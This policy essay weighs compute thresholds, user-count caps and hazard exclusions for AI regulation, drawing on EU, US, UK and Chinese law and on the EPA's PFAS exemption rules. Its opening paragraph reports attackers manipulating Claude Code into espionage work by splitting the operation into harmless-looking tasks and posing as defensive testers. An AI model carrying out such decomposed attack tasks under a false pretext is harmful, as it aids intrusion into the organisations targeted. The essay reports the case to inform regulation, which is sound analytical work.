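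Some abilities become clear only after release. In November 2025 Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that attackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its programming tool Claude Code against about 30 organisations, and that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work. The attackers split the operation into small tasks that looked harmless and told the model it was doing defensive testing. The attack was much stronger evidence than any earlier tests of what the model could do for a determined group.

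A developer can leave a wider margin, watch how people use the model, and test it again when new techniques appear. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can also add safeguards or withdraw access, but nobody can recall open weights. A deployment cap can also help by limiting how many people have the model when somebody discovers the ability, though not if that person is the attacker.

### Training compute as the stand-in

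Full testing is too expensive for every model that a company or university trains, so governments have mostly used training compute to choose which models to examine.

The EU AI Act in principle uses capability to decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risk. A model does if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51(2) (text at ai-act-law.eu) presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect it against theft.

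A developer can contest the presumption that its model has high-impact capabilities, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. If the Commission accepts the developer's argument, the extra duties end when it informs the developer. Otherwise, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the official guidelines, says the developer bears the burden of proof. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, on grounds such as its test results or number of users.

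Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models* describes two accepted methods of estimating compute before training starts, one based on the model's design and the other on the chips. For language models, a common approximation for the first method is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where tokens are the fragments of words the model reads in training. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text needs about 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the EU threshold.

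For the second method, the developer multiplies the number of chips by their speed and running time. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need a little over five weeks to perform 10^25 FLOP, and longer in practice because chips rarely sustain full speed. The company that rents out the chips could check the total without seeing the model.

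A developer has to reserve chips for a training run in advance, so it usually knows long before the end of training that it will cross the threshold. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers notify the Commission when they commit the resources for the main training run. This would give a regulator months to prepare.

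US laws use a figure ten times higher. Biden's rescinded executive order set 10^26. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have used the same figure and also required a training cost above $100 million. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also use 10^26. SB 53 includes compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

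### Why a fixed figure drifts

The same amount of compute can train a more capable model every year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At the central estimate, a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train could be matched two years later with about 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP, far below the EU threshold. Over the same two years, the largest training runs, growing fourfold a year, would become 16 times larger.

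A fixed threshold therefore misses new models that have abilities legislators once worried about, and catches more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reported that around 20 models appeared to exceed 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and that none was known to exceed 10^26. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that observers expected tens of models to pass the EU threshold in the following months.

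Whether to raise or lower the figure depends on its purpose. It should fall as algorithms improve if the aim is to find every model that could help with a particular weapon, but rise as the frontier advances if the aim is to find the most advanced models. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which suggests raising the figure. Heim and Koessler add that regulators could raise it if models at that level turn out to pose little risk, or to spare small developers as computing becomes cheaper.

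Developers can also get more ability out of a given amount of training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos examined four techniques that could become legal loopholes.

| Technique | How it works | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Train an existing model further on selected data | About 2% better performance once the extra training reaches 14.4% of the original compute |
| Model reuse, including distillation | Use an existing model to teach a new one | Up to about 10 times less training compute |
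| Model expansion | Enlarge a trained model and continue training it | 20 to 76% less training compute |
| More inference | Let the finished model do more computation for each answer | About 100 times less training compute, if each answer uses 100 to 1,000 times more |

These estimates are rough because the underlying experiments were not designed to measure savings, but some of the savings are large. At the top of the range for distillation, a developer could use 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU threshold, to match a model that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators allow for such savings when they calculate a model's compute, and that US rules count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute.

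Heim and Koessler would leave fine-tuning out of the compute count. In 2024 it usually took about 1% of the compute of the main training run, and other companies often fine-tune the same model many times. Excluding it was reasonable for small adjustments, but is harder to defend if a developer moves much of its training into later stages. The EU counts all the training a developer does before release. If another company modifies the model, however, the Commission's guidelines treat that company as a provider with its own duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. The company could add 30%, twice the amount at which Pistillo and Villalobos would start counting, and remain outside the rules for providers.

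The tradeoff between training and inference is a particular problem for a staged exemption. An answer that takes 1,000 times the usual computation costs roughly 1,000 times as much, so few companies would offer it to millions of people, but a small group with one valuable target might well pay for it. Neither a training-compute threshold nor a cap on users would reveal such use, although a limit on total inference might.

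The EU does not appear to have changed its threshold in 2026. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* reported a plan to brief member states in September 2025. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review among the Commission's priorities in February. Bertuzzi reported that by April 9 the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the amendments that took effect on July 27 did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models. The Commission therefore began enforcement in August with a threshold that dated from 2023. But a stable threshold has some value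 because a company planning a training run needs to know which duties will apply when the run ends.

### Compute as a first filter

When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, he questioned whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and compute or on its actual risks. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay from the following month, answers that somebody still has to decide which models to test. Without a filter, it argues, developers would run expensive tests on thousands of models that could not plausibly be dangerous, and small companies would find this hardest to afford. The essay recommends testing every model above a compute threshold and restricting only those whose results justify it. Heim and Koessler likewise want compute to trigger mainly notification and testing.

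The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote, argues that developers will design models to fall just under the threshold without making them less dangerous. Heim and Koessler, however, argue that compute is fairly hard to game, because a developer that cuts it will generally end up with a less capable and therefore less risky model. The evidence on distillation and inference has weakened that argument since 2024. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, sees the EU's one-dimensional thresholds as a significant departure from the Act's original technology-neutral approach.

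The case for a compute threshold is strongest for the first model to reach a dangerous ability. If the most capable models are also the ones with the largest training runs, a high threshold will cover that first model, but it will miss the cheaper models that reach the same ability a year or two later. The Transformer essay deliberately sets that problem aside. A staged exemption has to address it, because smaller developers with cheaper models are the most likely to use the exemption. If compute alone decided who qualified, the exemption would gradually cover models with abilities that had once required full testing.

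One fix, included in earlier versions of SB 1047, is to also cover any model whose abilities are similar to those of models above the threshold. The essay calls this a bit of a fudge, and it requires some testing of models below the threshold. A short, cheap set of tests for every applicant might be enough to identify the models that need a full examination, at least until those tests become too easy.

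Heim and Koessler also suggest combining training compute with the number of users, so that regulators catch the most widely used models as well as the most capable.

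## Using the amount of deployment as the trigger

Heim and Koessler suggest adding the number of users to a compute threshold. Most companies already know how many customers they have, but the law would still have to define "user", because the same deployment can have one user or two million depending on the definition.

### Choosing what to count

Suppose three companies each open one account with an AI developer and connect to its model through an *API* (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the model. The first builds a tutoring app. The second is a law firm that gives its staff a research assistant, and the third is a security firm whose three engineers run thousands of agents.

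| Deployment | Business customers | People using it | Queries per day | Agents running at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring app | 1 | 2 million | 4 million | 0 |
| Law firm's assistant | 1 | 500 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Security firm | 1 | 3 | 10 million | 5,000 |

A cap on business customers would count the three equally. A cap on people would restrict the tutoring app but not the security firm, while a cap on agents would do the reverse.

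Registered users are the easiest to count, but the total includes people who signed up and never came back, and it leaves out people who use a chatbot without an account. Monthly active users are a better measure of current use, provided the law defines how much use makes someone active. Even then, someone who asks two questions a month counts the same as someone who works with the model all day.

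Counting queries measures how heavily people use a model, but a query can be a one-line question or an instruction that starts hours of work. Counting tokens accounts for length, and developers already do it because they usually charge by the token. However, a long, harmless report uses far more tokens than a short, dangerous answer. Different models also divide the same text into different numbers of tokens, so a limit of a billion tokens would allow more text from some models than from others.

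Running agents are the least settled unit for measuring deployment. A law would have to specify whether an agent that starts ten helpers counts as one agent or eleven, and whether an idle agent counts. A limit on how many agents run at once also doesn't account for how long they run, since one agent running for 1,000 hours may do as much work as 1,000 agents running for an hour.

The best unit depends on the harm. Counting queries suits harm from a medical chatbot's wrong answers, while the number of people matters more for a shift in public opinion. A regulator concerned about the number of both people and agents could set a limit for each, say 100,000 users and 1,000 agents, and require full authorisation when a deployment passes either one. The security firm would then reach the agent limit with only three users.

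### Adding up users across companies

People can often get the same model from several companies. Amazon offers Anthropic's Claude models through its Bedrock service, for example, and the hosting company Replicate offers Meta's Llama models. No single company sees all of a model's users. In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Röttger and colleagues therefore propose that every host report its own count, whether or not it developed the model. The scheme has four steps:

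1. Each host counts the people in the EU who made more than N requests in a month to any of its general-purpose models, through a website, an app or an API. If the total is below a reporting threshold, the host reports nothing.
2. A host above the threshold counts the users of each model separately. For websites and apps, it counts registered accounts that made more than N requests, or internet (IP) addresses if people can use the service without registering. For an API, it counts customer accounts.
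3. Every month, the host sends these figures to the regulator in a standard file with one line per model.
4. The regulator adds up each model's users across all hosts and compares the total with the trigger.

Röttger and colleagues expect a reporting threshold in the thousands and a trigger in the millions. They leave N open, but it should be more than one, so that people who try a model once don't count, and low enough to include casual users. They base the reporting threshold on users because a host with few employees or little revenue may still serve many people. A host above the threshold would have to keep reporting until it could show that it had fallen below.

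An API count alone would record the tutoring app as a single user. But the scheme also treats the tutoring company as a host, because its customers use the model through its app, so the company has to report all two million of them. The regulator's total is 2,000,001, since the developer also reports the company's own account.

Röttger and colleagues accept this kind of double counting. A person also counts twice if they use the same model through two companies, or through one company's app and its API. The researchers expect the overall effect to be negligible, which is plausible for a trigger in the millions but less safe to assume for a low cap. If 4,000 enthusiasts each tried a new model through three hosts, the regulator would count 12,000 users, and a developer with a cap of 10,000 would appear to have broken it. To correct the total, the regulator would have to collect personal details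 and match accounts across companies.

The regulator also can't easily replace the hosts' reports with public information. Röttger and colleagues considered and rejected downloads, "likes" on Hugging Face, web searches, citations and news coverage. These figures indicate popularity, but they don't show how many people in the EU used a model in a given month, or when that number fell below the trigger again. Some are easy to inflate. Download figures don't exist for closed models, and for open models they can be a poor guide to the number of users, because a hosting company might serve a million people from one download and an automated testing system might download a model a thousand times without serving anyone.

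Surveys are hard to use too, because the AI Act's duties apply to particular models and few people know which version of a model they are using. Someone can tell an interviewer that they use ChatGPT, but probably not gpt-4o-2024-08-06. The regulator would also have to question a large, representative sample across the EU about once a month. Röttger and colleagues conclude that an accurate count needs figures from the hosts, but they don't settle whether the AI Act allows the EU to demand those figures.

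The scheme therefore relies on companies to honestly report the number that determines whether they have more duties. A regulator could inspect their records, but a second laboratory can't repeat the count the way it can repeat a capability test.

Regulators also face a *cold-start problem*. Nobody knows how many hosts there are or how many users each model has, so a regulator can't choose sensible thresholds until hosts start reporting. Röttger and colleagues suggest collecting reports for several months before setting the thresholds or imposing any duties. They expect a few hosts to serve most people and many small hosts to serve very few. The regulator might then set the reporting threshold to cover 90% of users, or the 100 largest hosts. These early reports would be less useful for choosing the trigger itself, because they would include how many people use each model but not how much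 harm that use does.

Röttger and colleagues designed their scheme to help classify models already in use, and a cap needs a faster one. If a model has a cap of 100,000 users and three hosts with 40,000 each, every host is below the cap but the model has 120,000 users, and nobody finds out until the regulator adds up the month's reports. The developer of a closed model could prevent this by giving each host a quota in its contract. The law would also have to define when a new version counts as a new model, or the count could reset with every update.

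### Why open weights defeat the count

A developer that publishes a model's weights has no contract with most of the people who run it, so it can't impose quotas on them. The reporting scheme still covers part of the use, because a large company that hosts an open model would report the model's users just as it would for a closed model. A company that runs the model for its own staff would also report them if enough of them use it.

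The scheme deliberately leaves out people who run a model only for themselves, because Röttger and colleagues don't expect these users to add much to a total in the millions and think it impractical to make individuals report. It also misses hosts below the reporting threshold. If the threshold were 1,000 users, 5,000 hosts with 900 users each could serve 4.5 million people without filing a single report. That pattern is unlikely if a few large hosts dominate, but the regulator would have trouble finding out whether it had occurred.

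Missing a few thousand private users hardly matters for the political and cultural biases that concern Röttger and colleagues, but it matters much more for weapons or cyberattacks. Someone planning an attack has a good reason to run a private copy, because then no company keeps a record of the requests or can close the account. The uncounted users are therefore probably more dangerous, on average, than the counted ones.

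The developer of an open-weight model also can't recall it to bring its deployment back under a cap. A regulator can order large hosts to stop offering the model and websites to delete the files, but anyone who has already downloaded the weights can keep using them and pass them on.

### Laws that already count users

Annex XIII of the EU AI Act, as Röttger and colleagues quoted it in 2025, presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU's internal market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The annex also lists the number of registered end-users, but sets no threshold for it.

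This presumption is weaker than the one for training compute, because passing 10,000 business users settles only one of several criteria that the Commission must weigh when deciding whether a model poses systemic risk.

The unit is also odd. Read literally, the annex counts businesses that could use the model, whether or not they do. If a cloud company with 50,000 business accounts in the EU added an obscure model to its catalogue, the model might meet the figure that day, before anyone had used it. A phone maker that installed a model on 50 million phones would count as one business user.

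The Digital Services Act (DSA) instead sets its threshold by number of users. Platforms and search engines are both covered once they average 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature averaged 120.4 million, according to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026). That was clearly above the threshold, but whether ChatGPT legally counts as a search engine was open to argument, because a chatbot writes an answer where a traditional search engine returns a list of links.

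The Commission hoped to finish the procedure in the first quarter of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*. It designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on August 31, its first such designation of an AI chatbot. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. That deadline is about 15 months after OpenAI disclosed a figure far above the threshold. The duties include assessing and reducing risks to elections, public security, minors and users' well-being, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

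By the time of the decision, ChatGPT had 159.1 million search users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that these are only some of its users, since many conversations never involve a web search. The decision doesn't appear to separate search from ChatGPT's other functions, and they think it is unsettled whether the Commission could designate the chat function on its own. The DSA also counts the users of a service, whereas Röttger and colleagues would count the users of a particular model. OpenAI could therefore replace the model behind ChatGPT with a more capable one without changing its DSA count.

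A service closer to the threshold has more reason to dispute the count. Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) describes the case of Stripchat, an adult website that the Commission designated in 2023. Its owner, Technius, reported about 31 million monthly users. It had removed duplicate visits from people with several devices, then subtracted another 49% to exclude visitors who looked at one page and left. The Commission replied that the visitor figure already left out most of these visitors, and arrived at about 62 million users, which put the site well above the threshold instead of well below it.

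Technius later recalculated the figure for the same period as about 37 million, again below the threshold. In October 2026 the EU's General Court upheld the designation anyway, because the Commission had to decide on the data available at the time. The DSA lets the Commission set a counting method, but the Commission never had, and the court held that companies could comply without one. The ruling was still open to appeal in November. An AI law that used a cap could avoid much of this argument by specifying in advance N, the period and how duplicates are treated.

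China has a much lower threshold for a narrower group of services. Its Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services took effect on July 15, 2026. They cover AI companions and other services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Customer service, work assistants and educational tools aren't covered unless they provide such interaction. A provider must assess the service's safety and report to the provincial internet regulator when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Both figures are unchanged from the December 2025 draft, which the Chinese news site Huanqiu published.

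The 100,000 figure is about one person in 14,000 in China, while the DSA's 45 million is about one in ten people in the EU. A low figure suits these services because Chinese regulators are worried about emotional dependence and the exploitation of vulnerable people, and a companion app can harm a lonely user however few others use it.

User numbers are also just one of several triggers in the Chinese rules. A provider must assess its service before launch, after a major technical change, and when a risk to national security or the public interest appears. Provincial or national regulators can order an assessment at any other time, according to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the final text. A service that reaches the user threshold has therefore already been assessed at least once. The new assessment must cover how many people use the service, how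 long they use it and how old they are, which a provider can't know at launch.

None of these laws makes a provider stop growing at its user threshold and wait for permission, as a staged exemption would.

### Small services with serious risks

Britain's Online Safety Act shows what a size trigger can miss. It applies to social media, search engines and other online services, and it places extra duties on those in three categories. According to *FAQs* (2026) from Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the Act, a service falls into Category 1, which has the strictest duties, if it has more than 34 million UK users, or more than 7 million if it both recommends content to users and lets them pass it on to others. The thresholds for the other two categories are 7 million and 3 million.

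Under these rules, a forum where 10,000 people encourage one another to self-harm can't be in any category. Before the bill became law, Carnegie UK's *Bringing small high-harm platforms into the Online Safety Bill* argued that some small platforms pose a very high risk but would miss the Category 1 threshold. Parliament changed the bill so that the government could include such platforms. But the government left them out despite appeals from suicide-prevention charities and campaigners against racist and misogynistic abuse, according to *Categorisation of services*, a commentary critical of the decision.

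The minister Maggie Jones (2025) set out the government's reasons in a letter to Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords. The Act allowed a threshold based on a service's features alone, but that might have covered hundreds of small, low-risk services. The Act did not allow the government to let Ofcom or coroners decide which small services were dangerous enough to include. The government also wanted to put the rules into effect promptly. Jones added that Ofcom's research had found that user numbers are important in how content spreads.

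The objection about handing over the decision concerns how Parliament wrote this Act, and other legislatures could write theirs differently. The risk of covering hundreds of harmless services is a better argument. A self-harm forum and a gardening forum may have the same features, so a rule that can't depend on what people do there must treat them alike. A good enough capability test could distinguish between two small AI models that look similar from outside.

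Simple thresholds did not bring the hoped-for speed, because they did not prevent a dispute about which services they should cover. Ofcom published its register of categorised services on July 10, 2026 (Littlewood and Miah, 2026, *Ofcom publishes Register of Categorised Services*). Slaughter and May's *OSA categorisation* notes that lawyers had expected it the previous summer, before a legal challenge by the Wikimedia Foundation delayed it.

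The government's supporters also replied that small services still have to obey the rest of the Act. The minister Patrick Vallance told the House of Lords that nobody was exempt (Hansard, 2025). All services covered by the Act must deal with illegal content and, where relevant, content harmful to children. Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes (2024), had already promised targeted enforcement against small, risky services. The gap in the British system is therefore narrower than critics suggest, though small services still do not have the extra duties. A staged exemption for AI would leave a wider gap if developers below the cap only had to fill in a registration form.

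### An easy test that comes late

A user count takes less judgement to apply than a capability threshold such as Anthropic's CB-2, even though people dispute how to count users. Once the counting method is fixed, a regulator only has to check whether the count is above the threshold. It doesn't need to employ a biologist or wait for experts to agree on how to test a model. Disputes like Stripchat's arise mainly when the count is near the threshold. A count of 120 million was clearly above the threshold of 45 million, even without a better counting method.

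A deployment count also spares most small firms the cost of full testing. If use is as concentrated as Röttger and colleagues expect, a trigger in the millions would cover only the most popular models. The exemption depends on how much a model is used, not on the size of the company, so a company with 20 employees and a very popular model would lose it, while a huge company with an unpopular model would keep it.

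The main weakness is delay. Ofcom averages a service's monthly users over six months, or over the time since launch if the service is younger than that. Suppose a new service starts with one million users and doubles every month. It passes the 7 million threshold in its fourth month, when it has eight million users, but its average is then only 3.75 million. Ofcom can't treat it as having passed the threshold until the sixth month, when the average first exceeds 7 million and the service has 32 million users.

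A regulator can shorten the delay by using only the latest month's figures, but a single busy month could then put a service over the threshold. Ofcom also publishes a list of services that are close to meeting the Category 1 conditions, which gives early warning but adds no duties. A cap on a closed model avoids this delay, but the first users still get the model before anyone has learned from its use.

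China deals with the delay by requiring an assessment at launch as well as at the user threshold. That works for a companion app, whose provider can check for age limits and emergency procedures before anyone signs up. For a frontier model, an assessment at launch requires a capability test to be ready before release, which removes the main advantage of using a user count, that regulators don't need such a test.

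## Deciding which models may use the exemption

Some models may be too dangerous to admit to a staged exemption, however small their deployment. A drafter therefore has to combine the two triggers, using a capability threshold to determine which models may enter the exemption and a deployment cap to limit how widely they are used within it. US chemical regulators have run a similar exemption since 1985. They began with a volume cap and a quick check of each chemical, and later excluded a whole class of chemicals.

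### The low-volume exemption for chemicals

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company that wants to make a new chemical in the United States must first notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and wait for its decision. The agency has 90 days to complete this full review but often takes years, as the Ninth Circuit noted in *Alaska Community Action on Toxics v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026).

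The low-volume exemption offers a faster review to companies that make no more than 10,000 kilograms of a chemical a year. The agency has 30 days for the review instead of 90, according to EPA (2025). The agency can set a limit below 10,000 kilograms for a particular chemical.

Chemicals have always had to meet conditions besides volume. The law allows EPA to grant an exemption only if it finds that the chemical "will not present an unreasonable risk" to health or the environment. EPA (2021) explained that its regulations provide for refusing an exemption if the chemical may cause serious harm to health or significant harm to the environment, or if questions about it would take more than 30 days to answer.

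This check had two weaknesses. Until January 2025, a company could start production if EPA did nothing for 30 days. EPA also couldn't issue the orders it uses after a full review to require tests or impose restrictions, so it had to judge an exemption mostly on what was already known.

EPA granted more than 600 of these exemptions for PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances), a large family of fluorine-based chemicals that manufacturers use in semiconductors, medical products and cars. Many PFAS last for an extremely long time in the environment, and many build up in people and animals.

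A yearly cap works poorly for persistent chemicals. If a factory releases 10,000 kilograms a year of something that never breaks down, 200,000 kilograms will be in the environment after 20 years without the factory exceeding its limit. The cap also applies to each exemption separately, so 600 exemptions would allow up to 6 million kilograms a year. Liskow and Ellis made a similar calculation for the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, in *Companies are not withdrawing PFAS exemptions on their own; EPA should*. They added that the public often can't find out how much companies actually make.

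### How one class of chemicals lost the exemption

In 2016 EPA asked companies to voluntarily give up 82 exemptions for long-chain PFAS, and they gave up more than half. In April 2021 it announced that it would generally refuse new exemption requests for PFAS, because 30 days was too short to assess such complicated chemicals. It still reviewed each request individually, but it granted none of the eight it received over the next few years.

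In December 2024 the agency turned this practice into a rule, which took effect the following month. It now refuses any exemption request for a PFAS without studying it (EPA, 2024). The rule defines PFAS by chemical structure, so a company can tell whether its product counts as one. The rule also covers chemicals likely to break down into a PFAS or contain one as an impurity. A company that still wants to make the chemical must go through the full review.

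The same rule also covers chemicals that are persistent, build up in living things and are toxic, known as PBTs, but treats them less strictly. They lose the exemption only if EPA expects releases to the environment and potentially unreasonable exposure. EPA expects to refuse most requests for PBTs, but it would generally allow a PBT that a factory uses in a closed system to make semiconductors, if workers and the public have practically no contact with it and the factory can dispose of it properly.

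Both are *hazard exclusions*, rules that bar a dangerous class of product from an exemption whatever its volume. The PFAS exclusion always applies, while the PBT exclusion depends on how the company will use the chemical.

EPA called the PFAS exclusion a procedural change, explaining that in most cases it could not determine within 30 days that a PFAS was safe enough. Because the change did not rest on a finding that all PFAS are dangerous, EPA did not revoke the old exemptions, though it kept the power to revoke them one by one.

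The American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical manufacturers, objected that PFAS differ widely in their effects and that a single rule for all of them was unscientific. It also complained that the rule would push small quantities of important chemicals into a "slow, broken" review process, according to Indian Chemical News' *ACC statement on TSCA new chemicals review final procedural rule* (2024).

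EPA agreed that PFAS are a broad category and that regulators should generally assess them individually or in groups with similar properties. But a PFAS that can't use the exemption isn't banned. It goes through the full review, which assesses each chemical individually. The complaint about delay is stronger. EPA estimated that using the full process instead of the exemption would cost a company about $61,000 more per PFAS notice, not including the cost of waiting.

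EPA's short review is also slow. In March 2025, the agency had 79 low-volume requests awaiting a risk assessment, and a dedicated team worked through them in two months. But EPA was still missing its 30-day deadline in 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026). Its backlog of all new-chemical submissions was 571 on June 1, only 13 fewer than in January.

Environmental groups challenged the rule in court, arguing that EPA should have barred all PBTs from the exemptions, as it had barred PFAS. Industry wanted to keep the exemptions, and in a March 2026 brief the American Chemistry Council (2026) told the court that its members had relied on them for decades.

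On August 26, 2026, the Ninth Circuit rejected the challenges, holding that the law lets EPA decide case by case and that doing so was reasonable for a rule about chemicals nobody has invented yet. The judges did not discuss the PFAS exclusion, which stayed in place with the rest of the rule. ArentFox Schiff's *No Ban, No Problem* points out that the decision does not bind later courts. A Senate discussion draft would write a modified version of the low-volume exemption into the statute, according to Arnold & Porter's *The Chemical Compound* (2026), but nobody had formally introduced it by mid-2026.

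Most of the old PFAS exemptions remain in force. EPA started another voluntary programme in 2021, and after eleven months companies had withdrawn fewer than 3% of the exemptions. By September 2026, EPA's *PFAS Low Volume Exemption Stewardship Program* listed 58 withdrawals, fewer than one in ten, and the latest was from March 2024. Liskow and Ellis had predicted this, because a company that kept its exemption faced no penalty.

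### What carries over to AI

The best-known volume exemption for chemicals gives little support to the idea that a cap can replace a capability threshold. EPA checked each chemical for hazard from the start, and later found that even this check was too short for some of them. A cap reduces the harm from PFAS because that harm grows with quantity, but it would do much less against a model that can help somebody build a weapon.

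EPA's reasoning is also useful to an AI legislator. A regulator can exclude a class of models from the exemption by showing that a short review can't establish that they are safe, without having to prove that they are dangerous. The weakness of current capability tests then becomes a reason to send a model to full review, when the regulator might otherwise have let it through for lack of evidence.

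Applied strictly, though, this principle would exclude almost every frontier model. Anthropic and OpenAI have already released models under stricter protections because they could not rule out a dangerous ability. If the companies can't rule it out after months of work, a regulator with 30 days probably can't either. The exemption would then mainly serve models well behind the frontier, or narrow ones such as speech transcribers. That may be what legislators want, but they shouldn't advertise it as a way for new frontier models to reach the market.

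The comparison fails when it comes to defining the dangerous class. A chemist can recognise a PFAS from its formula before anybody makes it, but nobody can tell from a model's design what it will be able to do. A drafter has to rely on a test or on features that are visible in advance, such as the amount of training compute, training on the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses, or a plan to publish the weights. Each can mislead. A model trained on virus genomes might be useful only to vaccine researchers, while an ordinary chatbot might have learned dangerous information from textbooks.

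Open-weight models come closest to having the persistence that made PFAS a problem, because nobody can recall the copies. Excluding them from the exemption would also be easy, because a developer knows whether it means to publish the weights. But like the PFAS rule, the exclusion would cover harmless products, including small models that students and hospitals run on their own computers. A drafter could exclude only those open-weight models that an inexpensive test can't show to be harmless.

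EPA's treatment of PBTs might suit some closed models better. Suppose a model is good at finding flaws in software, and a power company wants to use it to check its systems on a network with no outside connection. A categorical rule would send the model to full review, but a rule based on exposure could exempt it if the developer showed that the network was isolated and that the power company's staff could not copy the model. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face suggests that a regulator should demand good evidence of isolation.

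A drafter could also adapt the rule on breakdown products to cover smaller models distilled from barred ones. These models may inherit the dangerous ability while falling below any compute threshold, so the drafter could bar them too unless the developer shows that the ability did not carry over.

### Tonnage bands and rare diseases

The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, uses volume to decide how much a company must find out about a substance. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne a year must register the substance and supply basic safety data. It must supply more at 10 tonnes, and more again at 100 and 1,000. Separate rules address hazard. If the EU places a substance on its authorisation list, for example because it causes cancer, companies need permission to use it. No minimum tonnage applies, though there are exceptions for purposes such as scientific research.

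An AI law could separate the two questions in the same way, with reporting duties that grow with the number of users and safety duties that depend on what the model can do. But these duties would not be fully independent. Chemical regulators learn about hazards partly from the data that companies submit, and they get the least data about substances made in small amounts. If an AI law required hardly any testing of models with few users, regulators would have little chance of noticing that one of them belonged on the list of dangerous models.

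The US *humanitarian device exemption* instead depends on how many people a disease or condition affects. It covers medical devices for those that affect no more than 8,000 people a year in the United States, a limit Congress raised from 4,000 in 2016. The manufacturer doesn't have to prove that its device is effective, because it would struggle to find enough patients for a large trial. It still has to show that the device poses no unreasonable risk of illness or injury and that the probable benefit outweighs the risk. A hospital's review board or a similar local committee must ordinarily approve the device's use.

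The 8,000 limit applies to the number of people with the condition, whether or not they use the device. Strong sales therefore can't push a manufacturer over the limit, and the regulator knows the largest plausible number of patients before the first sale. This design could suit an AI tool for diagnosing one rare disease, but not a general-purpose chatbot, which has no natural population of users. The chatbot's developer can only promise to stop at a certain number of users.

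The device exemption relaxes the requirement to prove benefit, which is hard to do with a small group, but keeps the requirement to show reasonable safety. A staged exemption for AI could likewise waive duties that make little sense for a small deployment, such as studying the model's effect on elections, but still require a test of whether the model helps with weapons.

### Three ways to combine the triggers

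Suppose a law has a capability threshold and a cap of 100,000 users. It could require full authorisation when a model exceeds either limit, or only when it exceeds both. In a third design, a developer must show that its model is below the capability threshold before the exemption begins, and after that the model needs full authorisation only if it exceeds the user cap. The table shows how each design would treat some invented models.

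| Model | Either line is enough | Both are necessary | Capability ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework helper, tests find no danger, 5,000 users | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Translation app, tests find no danger, 20 million users | Full authorisation | Exempt | Full authorisation |
| Hacking assistant, tests find danger, 300 users | Full authorisation | Exempt | Full authorisation |
| Chatbot, tests find danger, 50 million users | Full authorisation | Full authorisation | Full authorisation |
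| New model, nobody has tested it, 5,000 users | Exempt for now | Exempt | No entry until tested |

If a model must exceed both the capability threshold and the deployment cap to be regulated, the hacking assistant is exempt because it has few users, even though the regulator knows it is dangerous. Requiring both makes sense only for harms that need both ability and scale. Election manipulation by a political chatbot might be one, since the chatbot would have to be persuasive and widely used to change the result.

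The first and third designs treat tested models the same way but differ on untested ones. If crossing either line ends the exemption, an untested model stays exempt until the regulator shows that it has crossed one, whereas a ceiling requires the developer to show that the model is below it. EPA shifted the burden of proof in much the same way in 2024, when it stopped treating its own silence as approval.

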